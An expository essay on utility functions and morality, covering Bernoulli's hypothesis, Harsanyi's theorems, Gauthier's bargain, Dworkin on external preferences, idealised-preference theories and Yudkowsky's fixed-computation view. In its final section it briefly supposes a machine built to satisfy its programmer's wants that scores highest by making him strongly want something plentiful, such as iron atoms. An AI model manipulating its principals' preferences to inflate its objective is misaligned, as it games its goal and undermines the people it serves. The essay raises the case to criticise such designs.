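| K | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, an even chance of H or N has an expected good of 0.5, yet it is no better than a certain 0.25. Both columns fit the same ranking of gambles, so Dana's inference holds for either. But the amounts differ: the step from K up to H is two thirds of the step from L up to K in one column, and more than nine tenths of it in the other.

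Arrow thought this mattered for public policy. In a passage that Broome quotes, Arrow wrote that if governments treated these utilities as amounts of welfare, the distribution of income would depend on "the tastes of individuals for gambling".

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The first of the two explanations assumes that risk to good is neutral, meaning that getting an amount of good for certain is as good as any gamble with the same expected amount. Broome calls this Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who seems to have relied on it in 1738. Bernoulli showed how $100 for certain can be better than an even chance of $200 or nothing. The second $100 does a person less good than the first, so the gamble has a lower expected amount of good. Bernoulli didn't ask whether risk might still be bad once we have converted money into good, which Broome regards as an easy next step.

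Broome finds Bernoulli's hypothesis implausible at first sight. Suppose that the goodness of someone's day is just the number of hours she spends thinking about deep problems in philosophy. The hypothesis implies that one hour for certain is no better for her than an even chance of two hours or none. But the axioms allow the certain hour to be better, as long as her utility rises more and more slowly as her good increases, like a square root.

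Broome suspects that the double meaning of "utility" led many economists to adopt the hypothesis. A person who satisfies the axioms is by definition neutral about risk to her utility, which is easy to mistake for neutrality about risk to her good.

### Is the dispute only about words?

The best-known version of the objection concerns Harsanyi, who proved that, under certain conditions, the overall goodness of an outcome is a sum of individual people's utilities. He took this to support utilitarianism. Sen and the economist John Weymark replied that utilitarians add up wellbeing, and that Harsanyi had given no reason to think his utilities measure it. Even if the life with the higher utility is the better one for a person, the difference in utility might not match how much better it is.

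The two sides had trouble understanding each other. Greaves quotes a dialogue Sen wrote in which one speaker asks what numbers for welfare could mean if they aren't von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The other answers that they reflect "my views of the welfare levels and gaps". Harsanyi thought Sen was willing to maximise the same sum as a utilitarian and merely refused to call it welfare.

Greaves sides with Harsanyi because she thinks the word "wellbeing" was too vague for Sen and Weymark's question to have an answer. Suppose people moving cubic boxes ask whether a box that is twice as big needs a doorway that is twice as wide. They know which boxes are bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. In the same way, people before the 1940s could often say which of two lives was better, but their use of "wellbeing" didn't settle what would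 make one improvement twice as large as another. Harsanyi was therefore free to choose a meaning, much as physicists after Einstein could decide which of two quantities to call "mass". He could give utilitarianism a definite meaning by stipulating that amounts of wellbeing match expectational utility, and then ask whether it was true.

Whether this works depends on whether we have another way to compare amounts. Some philosophers and economists have suggested counting just-noticeable steps in pleasure, or measuring whatever happens in the brain when people are happy. Greaves answers that we have no reason to think equal numbers of steps, or equal changes in the brain, are equally important. Expectational utility at least comes from judgements about what is worth risking for what.

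Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, describe a more serious rival, which is to rank improvements directly. Dana could ask whether replacing N with L is as great an improvement as replacing L with H. If she has a firm answer that doesn't depend on her views about risk, it is a real question whether her utilities measure amounts of good, and the answer could be no. Greaves's reply is convincing only if such judgements are too vague to settle the matter. Examples of these judgements tend to be rough, such as the platitude that $100 does more good to a poor person than to a rich one, which fits many different scales.

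Broome also gives a positive reason to accept Bernoulli's hypothesis. He suggests that one amount of good is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh them together. Exchanging L for an even chance of H or N brings equal chances of gaining the rest of the night and losing the hour. Since Dana thinks the exchange makes things neither better nor worse, the gain and the loss count equally, so we might conclude that they are the same size. Broome admits that this argument is weak by itself, because it ignores the possibility that risk is bad. He thinks Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it, because the same utilities would also determine how one person's gain weighs against another's loss.

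If we define amounts of good by utility, we can no longer say that an hour's relief is as good as an even chance of a night's relief *because* it does half as much good as the night's relief. Doing half as much good would just mean being as good as that gamble. This is the explanatory circle again, with betterness in place of preference. It isn't a problem for someone who only wants to measure betterness, as long as she doesn't use the amounts to explain it.

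### Priority to the worse off

Prioritarians think that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. Suppose two people could have 5 units of wellbeing each, or one could have 10 and the other none. The totals are the same, so utilitarians are indifferent. If we instead add up the square roots of each person's wellbeing, as a prioritarian might, the equal outcome scores about 4.5 and the unequal one about 3.2.

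The same curve makes risk bad for a single person. A guaranteed 5 has a square root of about 2.2, while an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected square root of about 1.6. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, like Broome in *General and Personal Good*, explain that if Harsanyi's conditions hold, his theorem ties priority for the worse off to risk aversion, and utilitarianism to risk neutrality. This link is surprising, because inequality between people raises a question of fairness that doesn't arise when one person takes a chance with her own good.

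If we make Bernoulli's hypothesis true by definition, the curve becomes a straight line and the extra weight for the worse off disappears. Two benefits then have the same size only if they count equally, so a prioritarian can't say that one of two equal benefits matters more. Broome doesn't think this refutes the prioritarian, but she has to supply another measure of wellbeing or reject one of Harsanyi's conditions. Ranking improvements directly would give her such a measure, if people can do it reliably enough.

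Some prioritarians accept leximin, a rule that compares the worst-off people in two outcomes, then the second worst off if the worst off are tied, and so on. Its ranking is complete and transitive, but, like Ruth's refusal to risk breaking a promise, it can't be represented by a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number. Broome therefore advises philosophers to start with claims about what is better than what, and to look for a function afterwards.

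### Gaps and cycles

Perhaps some things are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good. Broome treats the structure of betterness in such cases as an open question, and asks whether the apparent gaps are really a kind of vagueness. If there are such gaps, Dana can draw fewer conclusions, but she can still draw some. Suppose that functions with any utility for K from 0.7 to 0.9 describe betterness equally well. An even chance of H or L, at 0.75, is better than K on some of these functions and worse on others, so Dana can't conclude that either is better. But a 20% chance of H and otherwise L has a utility of 0.6, which is below K on all of them, so she should still conclude that keeping the promise is better.

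Cycles would be a more serious problem. The philosopher Larry Temkin once argued that for any pain, there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. If betterness were transitive, he thought, a long enough mild headache could then be worse than torture. He concluded that betterness isn't transitive, because no mild headache could be worse than torture, however long it lasted.

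Broome answers with a function. Adapted to pain, it gives a pain of intensity q that lasts t years a badness of

q × t/(t + 1).

A year of torture at intensity 100 has a badness of 50. Two years at intensity 90 are worse (60), as are four years at 80 (64) and fourteen years at 70 (about 65.3). There is always a milder pain that is worse if it lasts long enough, but the reductions in intensity have to get smaller and smaller. A headache of intensity 1 never reaches a badness of 1, however long it lasts. So Temkin's judgements were consistent with transitivity. Ken Binmore and Voorhoeve pointed out the mistake in 2003, and Broome believes Temkin has avoided it since.

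Here one utility formula is enough to show that the judgements don't conflict, though it doesn't explain them. But this result depends on the steps shrinking. Suppose instead that a pain 10 units less intense can always be worse if it lasts long enough. Nine such reductions take us from torture at 100 to a dull ache at 10, so transitivity implies that a long enough ache is worse than the torture. Someone who accepts each step but can't accept the conclusion has a reason to doubt transitivity, whatever the grammar of "better" suggests. Without transitivity, Dana's verdict about the promise would no longer follow either, because she reached it through a chain of comparisons.

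## Building the function from non-moral preferences

The first premise of the circularity argument is that Dana's utility function contains morality, because it represents all her preferences, including moral ones. A theorist can deny this premise by building the function from something else, such as what people enjoy or want for themselves. If the theorist can then derive from this function that Dana should keep her promise, the function supports that judgement without having been built from it. But the derivation can't rely on another moral judgement.

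### Pleasure and pain

Bentham thought that a person's wellbeing consists in having pleasure and avoiding pain. We can try to find out how much pain a stranger is in without deciding what anyone ought to do about it. But a follower of Bentham needs further principles, which are not themselves facts about pleasure, to get from such facts to a morality. Broome lists three in *Modern utilitarianism*: the goodness of a state of affairs is its goodness for people, this goodness is the total of their wellbeing, and one should do whatever has the best consequences.

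Bentham's slogan "each to count for one and none for more than one" is also a moral principle. It requires us to value a peasant's pleasure as much as a lord's but, as Broome points out, not to make the two equally happy. If some people get more pleasure than others from the same wealth, total pleasure will be highest when they have more wealth, a conclusion the economist Francis Edgeworth embraced in 1881. Someone who thinks equal treatment means equal shares can agree with Edgeworth about every fact of pleasure and pain but disagree about how to divide the wealth.

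People's moral views also affect what they feel. Suppose that staying for an hour would spare the stranger 3 units of pain and cost Dana's friend 2 units of boredom. Ben should stay, because staying improves the total by 1. But Dana would feel 2 units of guilt if she stayed, which would lower the total by 1, so she should go. Her belief that breaking promises is wrong changes what she should do, even though the sum counts only the guilt it causes. If someone talked her out of that belief, she would no longer feel the guilt and should stay.

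A hedonist can accept this, since guilt is painful. It is harder to accept in an example from Bernard Williams, which *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) retells. A prejudiced majority finds the mere presence of a small minority very disagreeable. If the majority is large enough, its discomfort outweighs the suffering that removing the minority would cause.

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, rejected hedonism for other reasons. People want real success and real love, not just the belief that they have them, even if they could never tell the difference. Parents who make sacrifices for their children usually do so for the children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. He therefore took utility to represent preferences. This describes people's motives more accurately, but people can have preferences about anything, including what is right, so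 the theorist now has to decide which preferences to leave out.

### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked what constraints rational people would accept if they took no interest in one another's interests. He didn't believe that people are like this. He assumed it because he wanted a morality that would bind people whether or not they cared about each other, and because he worried that affection makes people easy to exploit.

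In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Adam and Eve would each get 3 instead of 2 if they agreed to choose Dove and kept to it, but a straightforward maximiser would break the agreement. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a *constrained* maximiser, who keeps such agreements with people she expects to keep them too. Others can often tell what kind of person she is, so she gets opportunities to cooperate that straightforward maximisers don't.

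Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other 80% of the time and get 3 each; otherwise they play safe and get 2 each. When one of them meets a straightforward maximiser, she wrongly trusts him 20% of the time, which gives her 1 and him 4; otherwise both get 2. Two straightforward maximisers also get 2 each. Constrained maximisers then average 2.3 and straightforward ones 2.2, so constrained maximisers do better. If they wrongly trust straightforward maximisers 30% of the time, the averages are 2.25 and 2.3, so straightforward maximisers do better. The argument uses no moral premise, but its conclusion depends on how good people are at spotting cheats.

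Gauthier also needs to say what people would agree to, and that depends on where the bargaining starts. Suppose Ann and Bob can grow 12 sacks of grain together, while Ann would have 4 alone and Bob 2. If each values every sack equally, Gauthier's bargaining rule splits the 6 extra sacks evenly, so Ann gets 7 and Bob 5. But if Ann steals Bob's 2 sacks before they negotiate, they start from 6 and 0, and the same rule gives Ann 9 and Bob 3.

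To exclude this, Gauthier required that nobody start with gains made by worsening someone else's position, a condition he based on John Locke's theory of property. It looks like a moral rule against theft, but he argued that rational people would insist on it anyway. In his parable, slaves agree to go on serving their masters if the masters give up coercion. Once the coercion ends, the former slaves see no reason to keep the bargain. More generally, anyone known to honour such bargains would give others a reason to rob him before bargaining.

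That is a good reason for Bob to refuse if he can manage without the 3 sacks. If he would starve without them, he may do better to accept, and Ann may know it. So Gauthier's argument protects people who can credibly refuse an unfair deal. To protect the others, he seems to need the judgement that Ann shouldn't have stolen the grain.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi started with more of people's preferences than Gauthier did, and tried to show that a rational way of combining them must be utilitarian. His aggregation theorem, published in 1955, has three conditions. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, they are:

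- Each person's ranking of prospects, by how good they are for that person, satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
- The moral ranking, which orders prospects by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto principle, named after the economist.)

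Harsanyi's conclusion is that there are weights a₁, …, aₙ, all positive, such that the moral ranking orders prospects by the expected value of

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a short proof to explain how a sum follows from conditions that don't mention adding people's utilities. In the proof, Ann's and Bob's utility scales each run from 0 to 1, W(a, b) is the moral utility of an outcome in which Ann has a and Bob has b, and W(0, 0) is set at 0.

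1. Compare an even chance of (a, b) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (a, 0) or (0, b). Ann has an even chance of a or 0 in both cases, and Bob has an even chance of b or 0. The prospects are equally good for each of them, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good overall. Therefore W(a, b) = W(a, 0) + W(0, b).
2. For Ann, having a for certain is exactly as good as having 1 with probability a and otherwise 0. Bob has 0 either way, so the Pareto principle gives W(a, 0) = a × W(1, 0). By the same reasoning, W(0, b) = b × W(0, 1).
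3. Putting these together, W(a, b) = W(1, 0) × a + W(0, 1) × b, which is a weighted sum.

A person who cares about equality may object to the first step. If a and b are both 1, one coin toss makes Ann and Bob equally well off however it lands, while the other toss always gives one of them everything and the other nothing. The Pareto principle treats this difference as irrelevant because the unequal toss isn't worse for either of them beforehand. That may be right, but it is a moral judgement.

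The theorem also does not determine the weights. A ranking that gives Ann's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 meets every condition. To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing. So the moral idea that everybody counts equally is a separate premise, just as it was for Bentham.

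Applying the Pareto principle to people's actual preferences creates a further problem. In a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, Broome points out that Harsanyi's conditions then contradict each other when people disagree about probabilities, as the farmers in the flooded valley did. Someone who bases a person's good on her preferences can keep the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain, but this weaker principle doesn't imply that people's good should be added up, so adding it up needs a separate justification.

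### A chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's other well-known argument, from 1953, imagines an observer who must choose a society to live in without knowing who she will be. She has an equal chance of being each of its n members, and will have that person's tastes as well as that person's circumstances. If she maximises expected utility, she will choose the society with the highest value of

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n.

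With a fixed population, the highest average is also the highest total, so she chooses as a utilitarian would. For example, she prefers a society whose three members have utilities of 10, 10 and 1 to one in which they all have 6, since the averages are 7 and 6. This assumes that utility measures how well off people are, which Sen and Weymark denied. Rawls later used a similar thought experiment to defend a rule that favours the worst off, which would suggest choosing the equal society here.

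The equal chances have the same effect as equal weights. If the observer had a 90% chance of being Ann, Ann's utility would count for nine tenths of the result. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, places the argument in a long tradition that takes impartiality to be the distinctive feature of moral judgements. Harsanyi could therefore reply that he isn't adding a moral premise, only defining what makes a preference moral. But Ben knows that he is Ben, and a definition of "moral" doesn't give him a reason to care what he would choose if he might be the stranger.

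The observer also has to compare being Ann with being Bob. Harsanyi called preferences between being one person and being another *extended* preferences. Broome gives the example of preferring to be Antony, with all his personal features, to being Cleopatra with all of hers. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) describes extended preferences as an attempt to answer the important objection that preference-based theories of wellbeing can't make sense of comparisons between people. Many economists do make such comparisons, including, according to Adler's *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, those who evaluate policies with social welfare functions.

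Harsanyi thought that everyone would have the same extended preferences if they took all the causes of people's tastes into account. Broome disagrees in his chapter for Fleurbaey and colleagues. He values philosophy more than economics, so he would rather have a philosopher's life and values than an economist's, while an economist may prefer the reverse without either of them being misinformed. If there were a fact about which life is better, well-informed people might agree about it, but their preferences would then follow from what is good instead of determining it.

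Dana's own extended preferences would probably have moral content too. She might prefer to be a poor woman who keeps her word than a rich one who cheats. If she is the observer, her judgement about promises affects how she compares the two lives, even though the theorist removed that judgement from what she wants for herself.

Binmore tries to explain extended preferences without any moral premise. He argues that social evolution will make them converge, because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. On Broome's account of the model, people end up attributing stronger preferences to those with more bargaining power. Utilitarianism would then give the powerful the same large share they would have taken in a free-for-all. Binmore's explanation does keep morality out. But as Broome says, it is a natural history of ethical beliefs, which may explain why people will come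 to hold them but gives no grounds for holding them.

### The park and the library

These theories all have to exclude at least some moral preferences from the inputs. An example shows why. Suppose a town can build either a park or a library. Person A would gain 3 from the park, and person B would gain 4 from the library. Person C wouldn't use either, but wants A's interest to be served, with a strength of 2.

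| | Park | Library |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| Total without C | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| Total with C | 5 | 4 |

Adding C changes what the town should build from the library to the park, though nobody would get any more use out of the park.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose argument Chang examines, would call A's and B's preferences *personal*, because they are about what A and B themselves will enjoy. C's is *external*, because it is about what someone else will get. People can hold either kind of preference for the same policy. A white applicant to a segregated law school might favour segregation because it improves his chances, or because he has contempt for black people. Dworkin objected that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. A's interest in the park counts once through A and again through C, so B loses because A is better liked.

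H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving C's preference out would be *undercounting*, because C is a member of the community too and this is what C wants. Chang thinks the charge of double counting begs the question, since it holds only if we have already decided that C's preference shouldn't count. Dworkin later said he meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Hart's reply is fair if C is just fond of A. But suppose C thinks that A deserves the park. The sum that was supposed to settle what the town ought to do now includes C's opinion on that very question. C couldn't then cite the total to support that opinion, because the library would have won without it. This is the justificatory circle again. With fifty people like C, the calculation would be little more than an opinion poll, and Chang says that a utilitarian who counts such preferences becomes in part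 a "political pollster".

Dworkin also argued that utilitarians can't consistently be neutral about some of these opinions. A Nazi wants Jews to have less of what they want because they are Jews. Utilitarianism weighs everyone's preferences equally, so it implies that the Nazi's theory is false. Chang answers that utilitarians can consistently think a theory false and still count the preferences of people who believe it. He also notes that the argument would exclude preferences based on any rival theory, including egalitarian ones such as Rawls's. It still seems awkward for a utilitarian to make B worse off for the sake of a view she is trying to talk C out of.

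### Harsanyi's exclusions

Harsanyi dealt with this by distinguishing a person's personal preferences from her ethical ones. Her personal preferences may give extra weight to herself, her family and her friends. Her ethical preferences are those she has when she tries to be impartial. He calculated social utility from personal preferences alone. This avoids the circle in C's case, because people's ethical preferences depend on the result of the calculation but don't affect it.

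Harsanyi's original theory doesn't exclude the same preferences as Dworkin's. If C is A's sister and wants the park out of affection, Harsanyi's theory counts her 2 points and the park wins. If she wants it because she thinks it is right, the theory excludes her points and the library wins. In 1988 Harsanyi accepted Dworkin's view that utilitarians should exclude all external preferences, even kind ones.

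He had already excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Sen's comparison, which Chang retells, shows why. In one society, the government takes some of a rich man's money and gives it to a poor man. In another, it lets the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. We can choose the cases so that each man has the same utility in both societies. A theory based only on utilities must then rank the two societies as equally good.

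R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians needn't worry about such cases, because no actual Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews was intense enough to outweigh their suffering. Chang answers that we can increase the number of Nazis. If each persecutor gains 1 unit and a single victim loses 1,000, then 1,001 persecutors are enough. Giving cruel preferences a hundredth of their normal weight doesn't help, because 100,001 persecutors would still outweigh the victim. To avoid this, we have to exclude cruel preferences completely.

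Harsanyi justified this by arguing that our moral commitments to other people rest on general goodwill and sympathy. However much goodwill I have towards X, it can't oblige me to help him hurt Y out of malice. He wrote that a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but "not with his whole personality".

This is a good reason, and plainly a moral one. It doesn't make Harsanyi's theory circular, because he uses goodwill and impartiality to decide what goes into his function and then derives only particular verdicts from it, such as that the town should build the library. The function can give those verdicts some support, since nobody used them to construct it. But it can't support impartiality or goodwill, and Ben, who accepts neither, can reject its verdicts without making a mistake about anyone's preferences.

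The line around moral preferences is also hard to draw. Dworkin would exclude even an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling, and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would therefore count people's moral preferences about how to live their own lives, and exclude those about how others should live or be treated. Under Chang's rule, Dana's wish to keep her own promise would count. That seems more respectful of Dana, but it puts a moral judgement back into the inputs.

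### Wants that depend on each other

Someone might conclude that we must never let one person's utility depend on another's, because the calculation would then go round in a circle. But this kind of circle can be harmless. Suppose two people each enjoy something of their own and also care how well off the other is:

u₁ = 6 + 0.5·u₂

u₂ = 3 + 0.5·u₁

u₁ and u₂ each depend on the other, but we can solve for both. Substituting the second equation into the first gives u₁ = 7.5 + 0.25·u₁, so the only solution is u₁ = 10 and u₂ = 8. We can also reach this answer by starting with 6 and 3 and recalculating repeatedly, which gives 7.5 and 6, then 9 and 6.75, then 9.375 and 7.5. Each person's concern for the other adds less as we continue, and the numbers approach 10 and 8.

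Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, study couples like this one, in which each person's value is a weighted average of her own enjoyment and the other's overall value. The equations for the two values always have a single solution unless both people give their own enjoyment no weight. If the two disagree about which restaurant has the better food, they can still prefer different restaurants after taking each other into account.

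Caring too much causes trouble. Simon and colleagues mention the case in which each person counts the other's utility twice over:

u₁ = v₁ + 2·u₂

u₂ = v₂ + 2·u₁

Here v₁ and v₂ are what each person enjoys on their own account. If both are 3, the only solution is a utility of −3 for each, and more enjoyment would make their utilities even lower. These numbers satisfy the equations but make no sense as a description of two affectionate people. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) examines when larger groups have well-behaved solutions. One sufficient condition is that the weights each person gives to everyone else's utility add up to less than 1.

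Having a unique solution doesn't answer Dworkin's objection, however. The couple with utilities of 10 and 8 have a total of 18, but their own enjoyments, 6 and 3, come to only 9. Each unit of enjoyment has counted twice. This doesn't favour either of them over the other, because it applies to both equally. But it does favour them over a hermit whom nobody cares about, and who could have 10 units of enjoyment if the couple had none. The hermit would gain more enjoyment than the couple, yet the couple would have the higher total utility, by 18 to 10.

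### Wanting only what is right

Now suppose that each person wants only what the other wants:

u₁ = u₂

u₂ = u₁

Every equal pair is a solution, so both could have 10, 0 or −5. This is the exception that Simon and colleagues found, and they observe that it gives no information about how much value anyone gets. Two friends choosing a restaurant have a similar problem when each will only say "wherever you like".

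The same thing can happen with morality. Suppose everybody in the town wants only whatever is right, and the right choice is whichever best satisfies people's preferences. If the park is right, everyone wants the park, so building it satisfies their preferences and is right. The same reasoning supports the library if the library is right, so the townspeople could all be conscientious and still not know which to build.

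Even if a few people want something other than to do what is right, the function may still give more than one answer. Suppose, as before, that A gains 3 from the park and B gains 4 from the library, and that C wants whatever is right, with a strength of 2. If the library is right, C wants the library, and it wins by 6 to 3. If the park is right, C wants the park, and it wins by 5 to 4. So whichever answer we assume turns out to be right. If C's wish has a strength of only 0.5, the park can't win, because it would lose by 4 to 3.5 even with C's support. There is a single answer only if C's wish is weaker than the difference between A's and B's gains.

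Harsanyi removes this problem by separating personal from ethical preferences. The library wins 4 to 3 on personal preferences, and when C learns this, C wants the library. C's conscience still affects what C does, but it doesn't help determine what C's conscience should recommend.

### What the function gets wrong

A function built only from non-moral preferences may give verdicts that people judge to be morally wrong. Suppose, for example, that staying would spare the stranger 3 units of pain and cause Dana's friend 2. If we leave out Dana's moral views, the function implies that she should stay. Breaking her promise makes no difference in itself. If the friend has forgotten about the meeting and won't mind, Dana should break her promise even to spare the stranger a minute of discomfort.

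Some utilitarians reply that we should judge rules first and acts second. Broome gives the case of a prisoner whom the police know to be innocent but the public believes to be guilty. Punishing him may increase total wellbeing if it prevents deadly riots. A rule utilitarian answers that a society with just rules is happier than one that punishes innocent people when it is convenient, so the police should follow the just rules. The same reasoning supports keeping promises, because people need to be able to rely on them. This makes many utilitarian verdicts agree with common moral judgments, but it also makes the wrong done to the prisoner depend on which rules make a society happiest. Many people think punishing him would be wrong regardless of which rules do.

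Gauthier's theory has the opposite problem. It gives Dana a reason to keep agreements with people who keep theirs. But it gives her no reason to relieve the stranger's pain if he is only passing through and will never be able to do anything for her or anyone she deals with. Gauthier accepted that the morality he derived excludes animals and people who can't contribute to cooperation.

Dana could accept such verdicts and conclude that her old judgements were mistaken. Or she could correct the function by subtracting 2 whenever she breaks a promise. Staying would then score 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so she should go to meet her friend. But her judgement about promises would again be one of the inputs.

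## Ideal preferences and acceptable circles

People's actual preferences are often a poor guide even to their own good. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would be unhappy together. If she knew, she would presumably change her mind. So we could build her utility function from her idealised preferences, which are those she would have under better conditions, such as full information and clear reasoning. Harsanyi instead sorted people's preferences into those that count and those that don't.

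If Dana's function represents what she *would* prefer under better conditions, it can rank K above L even if she now prefers L, so she could discover that her present preference is a mistake. But somebody has to say which conditions are better, and that might require a moral judgement.

### The informed adviser

In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, though he doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances, and asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place. He would want to want clear liquids, so they are good for Lonnie. Railton doesn't ask what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because their situations differ. For example, Lonnie could use more information,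 which Lonnie-Plus doesn't need.

This is the Euthyphro question again, and Railton's answer is that Lonnie's adviser would want the liquids for him because they are good for him, rather than the reverse. A physicist who knew everything relevant about a sample of uranium might put the chance of a certain rate of decay at one fifth because that is the chance, and her judgement doesn't make it so. Similarly, facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him, and the same facts explain what a well-informed adviser would want.

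Tad, another dehydrated traveller, wants clear liquids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. We can explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did. Tad's *belief* that they matched wouldn't be enough to explain it, because Lonnie could believe the same about milk and still feel ill.

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's analysis works less well for things people want for their own sake. In Zhuang's example, David is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. To tell whether an informed David would want his actual self to go, it seems we must already know whether music is good for David, which is circular. If we say it's good for him because he already loves music, his good depends on his present state of mind. If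 we say he would come to love it once informed, that may give the actual David, who perhaps feels nothing when he hears music, no reason to go.

Railton can answer most of this. Even if we can't predict how David would react to the festival, facts about him could still determine his reaction, so our ignorance doesn't make the account circular. Railton can also let David's good depend on his psychology, as long as it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what is good for him. And the informed David has to imagine being a man who feels nothing for music, so he wouldn't recommend the festival just because he himself would enjoy it. But Zhuang is right that the account relies heavily on what a person happens to be like, and some people are cruel.

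### Information without kindness

With full information, Ben would know exactly how bored and hurt his friend will be if he doesn't turn up, but he might still not care. Railton admits in a footnote that some people may be "put together" in a way that gives them interests we find repulsive.

We could require the adviser to be fair and considerate as well as informed. Ben's adviser would then want him to keep his promise, but only because we had chosen an adviser who cares about fairness and consideration, so we couldn't use the adviser's preference to show Ben that he ought to care about them too. Anyone who idealises preferences therefore faces a dilemma. If she describes the better conditions in moral terms, her account is circular again, but if she leaves morality out, the idealised person may want terrible things.

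Railton accepts that an idealised person may want terrible things. He says a cruel person's ends can be good *for him* and still morally bad, and he defines moral rightness separately, as what it would be rational to approve of if we counted everyone's interests equally. This isn't circular, but the requirement to count everyone equally is a further moral idea, as it was for Bentham and Harsanyi. Railton also concedes that a rational person may have no reason to do what is right. Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it suits him, can agree that cheating is unjust and still ask why that should matter to him.

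David Lewis tried to deal with unusual people by asking what *we* would value. In *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999), he defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to want to want it. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes he didn't want it doesn't value it. He counts conditions as ideal when we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible. His accounts of valuing and ideal conditions use no moral terms, so he avoids the circle.

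The word "we" causes more trouble. Lewis thought that a speaker who calls something a value may first claim that all human beings would value it, then retreat to a smaller group if that is false, perhaps in the end to herself. If Ben wouldn't value keeping promises, Dana can still say that people like her would, but Ben can reply that people like him wouldn't. Lewis denied that his theory quite makes different things valuable whenever people's dispositions differ, but he thought it came "too close for comfort".

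### Could reason require us to care?

Michael Smith hoped for more agreement than this. His paper appeared with the original version of Lewis's in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). He later developed the view that what we have reason to do is whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, and that fully rational people would agree on what that is.

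Michael Smith's argument starts from an example of Philippa Foot's. The people of Leningrad defended their city through a siege without supposing that reason required them to love it, and Foot asked why moral people couldn't love justice and liberty in the same way. Smith replies that it would make no sense for someone from Leningrad to disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin, since people love the city they grow up in. If caring about justice were like that, we could dislike people who don't care about it, as Smith dislikes people who constantly grin, but we couldn't think they were making a mistake. Since we do think that, Smith concludes that we conceive of moral requirements as requirements of reason.

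He says this is a claim about how we think of moral requirements, and that there may be no such requirements. The same dilemma arises for the word "rational". Smith mentions a "principle of limited altruism" as a possible principle of reason. Including it makes Ben irrational by definition, but if we leave it out, we have to find out whether informed, clear-headed people would agree, and perhaps they wouldn't.

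Hubin (1999) points out in *What's Special About Humeanism* that any theory of reasons can say that rational people are moved by the reasons it recognises, if it also supplies its own account of "rational". He calls this an "empty boast". Suppose a theory says that we have reason to do whatever everyone would approve of from some imaginary standpoint. Its supporters can add that anyone unmoved by such approval isn't fully rational, but this gives nobody else a reason to believe the theory.

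Michael Smith compares morality with arithmetic. When we say that 7 + 5 is 12, we rely in the end on a disposition to answer that way, and nobody thinks this makes arithmetic arbitrary. That's a fair reply to anyone who demands a proof without assumptions. But a person who answers 13 will soon have trouble counting apples, and it's not clear that Ben will have similar trouble if he ignores promises.

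### Yudkowsky's fixed function

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, proposed in *The Meaning of Right* (2008) that "right" is the name of one particular function, which evaluates a situation by whether anyone was killed, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other things. Nobody can write the function down in full. On this view, "right" doesn't mean whatever we want or might come to want. Yudkowsky argues that if someone slipped him a pill that made him want to kill people, killing them still wouldn't be right, because the function doesn't depend on what he wants at the moment.

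He compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number of objects by five. Seventeen objects have a remainder of 2, and anyone who says 3 is mistaken, though the remainder isn't an extra physical property like electric charge.

*Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) explains the proposal with two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one calculator works out 2 + 3, while the other works out what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks that moral reasoning is like the first. He also describes a machine designed to do what its programmer wants. It scores 20 if the programmer weakly wants X and there are 20 units of X, and 60 if he strongly wants Y and there are 30 units of Y. The machine scores highest by making the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and then producing lots of it. Any function that rewards satisfying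 whatever people end up wanting has this serious problem, and a fixed function avoids it.

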